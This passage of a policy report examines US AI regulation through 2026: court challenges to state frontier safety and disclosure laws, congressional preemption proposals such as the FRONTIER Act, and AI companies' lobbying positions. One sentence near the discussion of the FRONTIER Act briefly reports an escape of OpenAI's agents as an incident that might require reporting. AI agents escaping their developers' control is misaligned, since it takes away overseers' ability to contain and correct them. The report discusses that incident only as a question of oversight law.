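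The pork producers came closer to winning on their claim that the law's costs outweighed its benefits. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, which weighs the two, and five thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. The producers lost because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, believed that judges cannot weigh money against the moral interest in treating animals humanely. The four dissenters would have sent the case back for a lower court to consider that claim. Perault and Ramaswamy write incorrectly that the dissenters would have invalidated California's law.

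An AI developer would therefore have an arguable case, though a hard one to win. In its favor, one AI model usually serves every state, whereas a pig farmer can raise some animals to California's standard and others more cheaply. Courts have also weighed the safety benefits of state rules before, when they struck down rules on equipment for trucks and trains.

But the frontier laws mostly require developers to write documents, publish them and report incidents. A company can do much of that work once and use it in all three states. Most of California's duties apply only to large developers, so they do not reach the startups Perault and Ramaswamy worry about. For a challenge to succeed, a judge would also have to find the cost of this paperwork clearly excessive compared with the benefit of reducing the risk of mass deaths. The commerce argument would be stronger if two states imposed requirements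 that no company could meet together, which has not happened. Judge Ishii also dismissed the carmakers' commerce claim before trial.

### Disclosure as compelled speech

The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to the frontier safety laws, because these laws work mainly by making companies disclose information. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish something about its products. Courts then choose among three tests to judge the requirement.

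| Test | When courts use it | What it demands of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | It must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive. |
| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech, such as advertising | It must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* | For commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | It must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive. |

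Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most disclosures that governments required businesses to make. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many other disclosures are controversial too.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has accepted versions of that argument against two of California's online safety laws. In 2024 it blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar subjects. It also blocked a law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children and the steps they took to reduce them. The court objected that the second law required businesses "to opine on" those risks.

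Business groups had mixed results in a case against CARB over two laws requiring companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and the financial risks they face from climate change. The US District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the state require reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, but temporarily blocked reporting on indirect emissions and financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but its climate risk is partly a matter of opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold had advised legislators in June to ask for facts rather than judgments.

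#### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The first major test for AI developers concerns Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law that took effect in January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether any of it is under copyright. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law.

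On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal treated the training data summaries the law requires as commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say, but Bernal found nothing in the law to support that. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would favor the more lenient *Zauderer* test. However, he applied the tougher *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but had not shown that it was likely to win.

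xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. California argued that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

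If xAI wins its challenge to AB 2013, the frontier laws will be harder to defend, because parts of them require more judgment from developers than AB 2013 does. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires large developers to publish resemble the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Incident reports are easier to defend because they mostly record what happened.

The safety frameworks fall somewhere in between. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose policies they already have. Most large AI developers had frameworks before SB 53, but the law also requires them to cover certain subjects. Bernal's reasoning about customers comparing products fits published documents well, but not the summaries of risks from internal use, which developers send to a state office and customers never see.

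### The Colorado case

Colorado legislators passed SB 24-205 in 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which AI systems lead to unfair decisions about people because of traits such as race. The law was not about frontier safety. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that it was the only state law Trump's order mentioned.

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. It relied on the First Amendment, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection, according to the National Law Review. The company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that Colorado was forcing it to change its training data and instructions to match the state's views on fairness and race, JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported.

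On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. It was the administration's first move in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that both of the department's claims are about equal protection. Those claims would be of little use against SB 53 or its counterparts, which don't address how AI systems treat different groups of people.

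That same day, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might soon replace the act, StateScoop reported. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI in the meantime. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the arrangement on April 27. Under it, Weiser would not investigate or penalize violations until two weeks after the court ruled on an injunction. xAI would request the injunction once Weiser had finished writing the act's regulations.

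In the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Chung acted on a joint motion, "for good cause shown", and cited the factors that judges in Colorado use to decide whether to pause a case. Chung did not rule on whether the act was constitutional, and the order does not bind a court hearing a challenge to another state's law. WLF's commentary counts this as the task force's first victory and describes the court as having "fully blocked enforcement", a description the order doesn't support.

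Colorado repealed its AI Act on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). WLF describes the replacement as narrower.

The lawsuit probably led legislators to act sooner, but it is hard to tell how much it had to do with the repeal. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original act but wanted major changes, legislators had already delayed it, and a working group had delivered a new draft in March. However, nobody had introduced a bill based on that draft when the parties asked for the pause, and the new law was in place within three weeks. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July a new federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the repealed act.

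### Have the frontier safety laws been challenged?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law in court. That isn't very surprising, since the laws largely require what the biggest developers were already doing, and a company that sued would have to explain why the public should not see its safety plans.

Delay has made an emergency order against SB 53 harder to get. In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. In September a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so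 a company seeking urgent relief from it would face the same objection. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so companies have more time to challenge them.

Preliminary injunctions have been hard to win in other technology cases too. In 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied requests from Meta, TikTok and Google, which were suing California's attorney general (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

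The Justice Department could sue over a frontier law without waiting for a company to sue first. WLF expects that to be harder than in Colorado, where the department joined a case xAI had already started. Each suit can also deal with only one law and may take years.

### How the position differs from that of car standards

California cannot enforce a car standard until EPA grants a waiver. The waiver for its first greenhouse gas limits took three and a half years. A state AI law takes effect on the date its legislature chose and stays in force unless a court or Congress stops it. For example, developers have had to comply with AB 2013 throughout xAI's appeal.

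A car standard with a waiver is also safer from other legal challenges than a state AI law. Congress may allow states to burden interstate commerce. The waiver provision gives California that permission for car standards, but no federal statute gives it for state AI laws. Exhaust limits also don't compel anyone to speak.

If courts struck down a state AI law under the dormant Commerce Clause, Congress could still pass a national safety law or let the states keep theirs. But the First Amendment also restricts Congress. If courts decided that a state cannot make developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, a federal law requiring the same thing and the disclosure standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider would probably both fail.

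## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress could override every state AI law at once, whereas a judge can strike down only a law that someone has challenged. Members have proposed this in several forms since May 2025. The early proposals included no safety rules to replace the state laws, while the later ones would have regulated frontier developers more strictly than any state does.

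### The moratorium of 2025

The budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 included a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decision systems. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The moratorium's supporters offered no federal rules to replace the state laws.

They used the budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority. Any other bill would have needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*.

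Senate rules confine such bills to budget matters, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Cruz then offered to shorten the ban from ten years to five, with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, accepted this version but soon withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

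Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to remove the provision. Cruz, who supported preemption, voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed. Still, supporters needed only a simple majority in a Senate their party controlled, and they could not get one.

### The defense bill and the White House framework

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They did not release the text, so other members could not tell which state laws the provision would override or for how long. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws later that month.

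In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework of recommendations for legislation. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and to override other state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome. States would have kept their general laws, protections for children and control over their own use of AI. The framework proposed federal action on subjects such as child safety and energy costs, but no binding safety duties for frontier developers and no new regulator. It set no end date for preemption.

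Congress did not enact it. The politics changed the following month, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the AI debate after people saw what the model could do in cyberattacks, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would still have allowed states to regulate how people use AI, and it would have preserved general laws and lawsuits over defective products.

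In exchange, the draft offered most of what the three state frontier laws require, and more. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists these duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
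- hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, to check both compliance with the framework and whether the framework is good enough;
- pay fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

The auditor's second task went well beyond the Illinois audit, which covers only compliance. The draft's fines were also heavier than California's. A company that left one violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe $30 million under the draft, but no more than $1 million under SB 53 if California counted it as a single violation. The draft did not require incident reports as quickly as New York and Illinois, which set a 72-hour deadline.

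Many of these duties come from California. The $500 million threshold, the reporting deadlines and the casualty and damage figures that define catastrophic risk all match SB 53. CSIS thought the modest state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal one, as SB 53 already had for these provisions.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office avoided saying that the draft would preempt the frontier laws. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and would preempt California's training data law, AB 2013, and part of a law on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill itself made no such distinction. For three years, states could have enforced the federal duties but not their own.

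The office compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general would share enforcement, so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". But the draft had no equivalent of California's waiver, so states could enforce only the federal standard, even if Congress or the Commerce Department chose a weak one.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor that states had built "into a federal ceiling". Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the harm from its preemption clause outweighed the good in the rest. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House was another obstacle because it had been skeptical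 of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Critics paid less attention to what would happen after the three years. According to the summary, only preemption would have expired. The duties on developers would have continued, and states could have added to them again unless Congress acted. Trahan's office said the end date would force Congress to stay engaged. It would also have given companies a strong reason to lobby for an extension of preemption.

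### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They had narrowed its preemption after objections, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases.

The bill replaced the single revenue threshold with tiers based mainly on spending, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*  (2026) explains.

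| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on new models; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing review by a licensed organization of whether its precautions are adequate |

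Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below, and the bill measures the figures over the preceding 36 months. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over that period would have to publish a framework, although its revenue is below SB 53's threshold for large developers. But only the largest companies would face an outside judgment on whether their precautions are good enough. The June draft required that judgment for every company with more than $500 million in revenue.

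The Commerce Department would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 sets no such minimum.

#### Emergency orders

The bill's largest addition was to let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if the secretary found that the activity posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state frontier law gives an official this power.

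Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on a developer on March 1. The developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asked on March 11, the secretary would have until April 10 to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would lapse by April 15 unless the secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed with new findings. Before a final order, the developer could go to court only with a constitutional claim. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

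Under the same section, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means, unless another law expressly referred to the section.

#### What states could still do

Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text posted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle it, or incident reporting. This preemption clause has no end date, and Trahan's office says it is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

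A state might dispute the word "new", arguing that obligations already in force when Congress acts are not new, or that a state duty identical to a federal one adds nothing. The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them and the sponsors' stated aim both weigh against these arguments. A court would have to decide unless Congress clarified the wording.

AB 2013 would probably survive because it requires summaries of training data whether or not they bear on catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, since it relies on general laws, which the bill preserves.

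The clause also doesn't expressly stop a state from banning the release of a dangerous model, as an early version of New York's RAISE Act would have done. The bill would therefore displace the mild disclosure laws that states have passed, but it might still allow stricter laws that no state has enacted. Developers could reasonably argue that a state ban obstructs the federal system of emergency orders. The section that protects state laws on AI use also does not protect duties on how developers train or release models.

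Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal rules, but the U.S. attorney general could take over. If the federal government sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. California and other plaintiffs continued their own suits after the Justice Department settled its 1969 smog case against the carmakers, but a state could not count on being able to do that under the Act.

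Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that week's escape of OpenAI's agents was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). California's emergency office took the view that SB 53 did not require a report of the escape, but the federal bill might have. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the official summary of the federal bill mentions no such condition.

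In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and to the bill's lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation, with double back pay for employees whose companies punished them.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

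### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators were meanwhile considering a draft that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters reported these terms on September 11 from interviews with aides and others close to the talks, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized them.

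Cruz led the talks with two other senators, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. A year earlier, Cruz had tried to suspend state AI laws with no federal safety rules in return. The negotiators were now arguing over how much power the government should have and who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

A duty of care could be much stricter than a disclosure law, because a company that had published a framework and fully followed it could still break the law if its precautions were inadequate. How strict the duty would be depends on wording that the senators had not published, including who could sue and what counts as adequate.

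### Did the offer grow?

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Duration | Safety duties for frontier developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May to July 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | 10 years, cut to 5 in talks | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | No text released | No text released | None announced | Leaders dropped it |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and others that unduly burden AI | No end date | None binding | Not enacted |
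| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | 3 years | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Sponsors moved its safety rules to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date | Similar duties in tiers, plus emergency orders; no whistleblower protection | Not enacted |
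| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws; exact scope unpublished | Unpublished | Duty of care; government could block releases | Not enacted |

The federal duties grew overall, but the FRONTIER Act dropped whistleblower protection and required fewer companies to have their precautions assessed. Preemption in the House bills also narrowed, from most AI laws to three subjects.

Earlier failure probably explains part of this. Once supporters of preemption could no longer use the budget bill, they needed Democratic votes, and a Democrat like Trahan would not give up state authority without getting something in return. Events mattered too, because Mythos and the Hugging Face attack made the dangers easier to believe, and by the summer of 2026 three states had shown that large developers could operate under safety laws. The sponsors also changed, so the later bills were not simply larger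 offers from the same people.

The sequence resembles the one that produced federal car standards between 1965 and 1967. In both periods, several states acted within a few years, companies asked for one national rule, and members of Congress offered a federal program in exchange for preemption. But in the 1960s Congress created the program first. It barred states from setting their own exhaust standards more than a year and a half after the federal ones were published, and California still won an exception. Supporters of overriding state AI laws asked for preemption first and added federal duties later. No proposal with a published text would let any state set a stricter standard in the areas where it would override state law.

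### When Congress has preempted state law before

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at technologies from aviation to genetically modified food and found that Congress has usually preempted states for one of three reasons: to keep conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone, or to rely on expertise that the federal government was better placed to build. When Congress preempted states, it nearly always set a federal rule, and it rarely preempted all state law on a subject.

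They thought a deal was most likely when an industry feared additional state laws more than any single federal law. The best time for a deal was after conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before states had become too committed to keeping them.

Their example of nutrition labels is closer to the 2026 House bills than the car standards are. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own food labels, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single rule. State leaders feared a weak federal standard with little enforcement. Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them, and the White House, skeptical at first, eventually supported the law. Obernolte and Trahan proposed much the same division of work. But the labeling deal depended on strict federal rules, and critics of preemption doubt that federal AI rules would be strict.

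Fu and Phillips-Robins published their article in September 2025, and state laws have since overtaken some of their judgments:

- They wrote that a few states were debating rules for model developers, mostly on transparency and whistleblowers. Three states have now enacted such rules, and Illinois added audits.
- They named Colorado as the best candidate for an outlier whose strict law might justify federal action. Colorado repealed that law in May 2026, so this reason for preemption is now weaker.

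Their main finding, that developers did not face a chaos of conflicting state rules, has held up better. A company can still comply with all three frontier laws at once. They also recommended that Congress begin with transparency and national security risks from frontier models rather than override all state AI laws, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act does.

Plans to build federal expertise, the third reason for preemption, have become more ambitious, but the expertise itself has not yet grown to match. Trahan's office put the budget of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, at $15 million, and the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year. States would give up their laws in return for a regulator that Congress still had to fund and staff.

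### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the change in control, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a single national standard that states help enforce. One sponsor, the California Democrat Scott Peters, calls the alternative a "fifty-state patchwork". Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation also want federal duties, but with states still free to go further. The White House wants to preempt state laws and, at least until the summer, preferred voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, days before the House draft appeared.

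Members of Congress are still writing new proposals. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a broad AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. It will need a majority in a Democratic House, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Republicans can no longer pass preemption through a budget bill on their own. Democrats can pass strict safety rules through the House, but to make them law they will need Republican senators and probably the president.

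The most likely bill is therefore still one that preempts state laws in exchange for binding federal duties, though because of the election, supporters of preemption must now concede more to get it. If talks fail, the state laws stand, so Democrats who like those laws can wait for a better offer. Companies that want a single rule have more reason to hurry, especially if other states follow Illinois and add their own requirements.

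## Industry arguments over who should regulate

Companies that oppose a state AI law often say they want regulation, but from the federal government. This is a venue argument, a claim that another level of government should make the rule. Carmakers made the same argument in the 1960s, although they would have preferred no standards at all. The argument can be right even when a company makes it for selfish reasons, so its merits should be considered before each company's conduct.

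### The case for Washington

OpenAI (2024) set out much of the case for federal regulation in a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener opposing SB 1047, California's first frontier safety bill. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are matters of national security, which federal defense and intelligence agencies understand better than any state does. It also argued that if states compete for the few people with the right expertise, every agency would have less of it. OpenAI warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China.

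The case is stronger because a developer usually offers one model to the whole country, so the state with the strictest law can end up setting the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. The R Street Institute complains in *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* that one governor now dictates the pace of AI innovation nationwide.

The point about expertise is convincing for testing, because a state office can't check whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent if the check depends on classified information. But the three state frontier laws rely on disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, not on tests of that kind. The federal government isn't fully equipped either. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the government lacks the access to models, up-to-date testing methods and developers' talent that it would need to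 evaluate frontier models by itself.

The strength of the complaint about voters depends on what the state law does. If California banned a model, people in Ohio would probably lose it too, without having had any say. They lose very little when California makes a company publish its safety plan, which they can also read. R Street overstates the problem when it writes that SB 53 lets California agencies "unilaterally decide whether new AI products are safe", because the law gives no agency that power.

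### What differing state laws cost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would leave the federal government $600 billion better off between 2026 and 2035. The gain would come from cheaper procurement and higher tax revenue, according to S&P Global (2025).

About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). So roughly 94 percent of the savings depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much more productive the economy would otherwise be.

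Even if the assumptions hold, the $600 billion figure is of little use for judging frontier safety laws. It measures the effect on the federal budget, not what companies pay to comply. It also covers state AI rules in general, and most of the 131 state AI laws that the same analysis counted as enacted in 2025 have nothing to do with frontier models. Finally, it estimates the gain from a pause. Replacing state rules with strict national ones would bring a different gain, because a federal law with binding duties would have costs of its own.

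Good figures for the cost of complying with the frontier laws are scarce, but the companies' own statements suggest that it is low. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Anthropic had a reason to make compliance sound easy because it wanted the bill to pass. OpenAI had the opposite incentive. Its chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom for relief from duplicate rules in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane 2025). Yet he also wrote that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI intended to sign, already imposed requirements similar to many that California was considering. Companies that follow the European code would therefore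 have much less left to do to comply with California's rules.

Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in SB 53, hired 20 people at $300,000 a year each to work solely on complying with state frontier laws. That would cost $6 million a year, or 1.2 percent of revenue. The staffing figures are invented and probably high, and the share would be far smaller for a company the size of OpenAI.

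Costs could rise if more states required audits and each insisted on its own auditor. Khan adds that audits and mandatory testing could impose a cost on startups just as they grow large enough to be covered. That worry is reasonable, but a federal audit would impose the same cost, so the objection applies to the requirement whether a state or the federal government sets it.

### What the companies have said

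OpenAI's position has changed the most. In its 2024 letter, the company supported federal regulation and named three bills it backed. One would have established the new U.S. AI Safety Institute in law, and the others concerned research resources and education. None would have imposed safety duties on developers. The company also cited voluntary commitments and President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked five months later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) likewise warned that SB 1047 would "duplicate the federal efforts", though Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models.

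In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for "light-touch" regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* reports that the company also lobbied publicly for a moratorium on state laws and cited SB 1047 as a reason. That August, Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state law if it signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements are voluntary, so under the second option California would have accepted terms the developer had negotiated in place of a state rule.

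By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing binding federal duties. Its blueprint, which Khan examines line by line, calls for published safety frameworks, annual audits, a mandatory federal evaluation before release, and preemption of the state frontier laws. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states work out a common approach and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. The federal evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release.

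A month later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the California, New York and Illinois laws and urged other states to copy them closely. He called Obernolte and Trahan's work "a productive step forward", which is short of an endorsement.

Anthropic was less hostile to state laws from the start. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its tests might quickly go out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). He opposed the ten-year moratorium in a 2025 op-ed, writing that without a federal plan it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop" (quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*).

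Anthropic has since become more protective of state law. In 2025 Amodei suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules that a federal standard would override, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) said Congress should leave state law alone unless federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Congress should displace only state rules on the specific tasks it had taken over. The framework's threshold for covered models is a tenth of the computing power in SB 53's definition. The framework would also require outside evaluation within six months and give governments several ways to stop a dangerous release.

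Anthropic has a commercial interest here as well. It already does much of what it proposes, so it would spend less to comply with strict rules than a rival that does not. German carmakers were in a similar position when they backed tighter European emission limits.

The other companies have said less in their own names. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025, trade groups including CTA and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against SB 53, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Microsoft also appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*. Senator Ted Cruz's framework, published in September 2025, called for light federal regulation and limits on state rules. His accompanying SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for exemptions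 from existing federal regulations. Neither the framework nor the bill would impose safety duties on frontier developers.

| | On state laws | On federal law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 (August 2024); asked California to accept the European code or a federal agreement instead of its own rules (August 2025); praised SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law (July 2026) | Backed bills without safety duties (2024); lobbied for the moratorium (2025); proposed binding duties with preemption (June 2026) |
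| Anthropic | "Mixed feelings" about SB 1047; endorsed SB 53 (September 2025); supported the Illinois bill (2026) | Opposed the moratorium (2025); proposed stricter duties with narrow preemption (June 2026) |
| Google | Objected to SB 1047 (2024) | Not on the list of supporters of Cruz's framework |
| Meta | Objected to SB 1047 (2024) | Backed Cruz's framework |
| Microsoft | Urged Congress to deal with differing state rules (2025) | Backed Cruz's framework |
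| Andreessen Horowitz | Objected to SB 1047 (2024); argued that the RAISE Act, as first passed, would control conduct in other states (September 2025) | Backed Cruz's framework |

Proposing duties in general is easier than backing a bill that contains them. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July 2026, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, collected endorsements in a press release, *What They're Saying*. The release quotes researchers, advocacy groups and would-be auditors, but no AI developer or investor, though their absence does not show that they opposed the bill. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports the AI industry, called the bill "a serious step forward" in the release.

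### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated early political spending on AI. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

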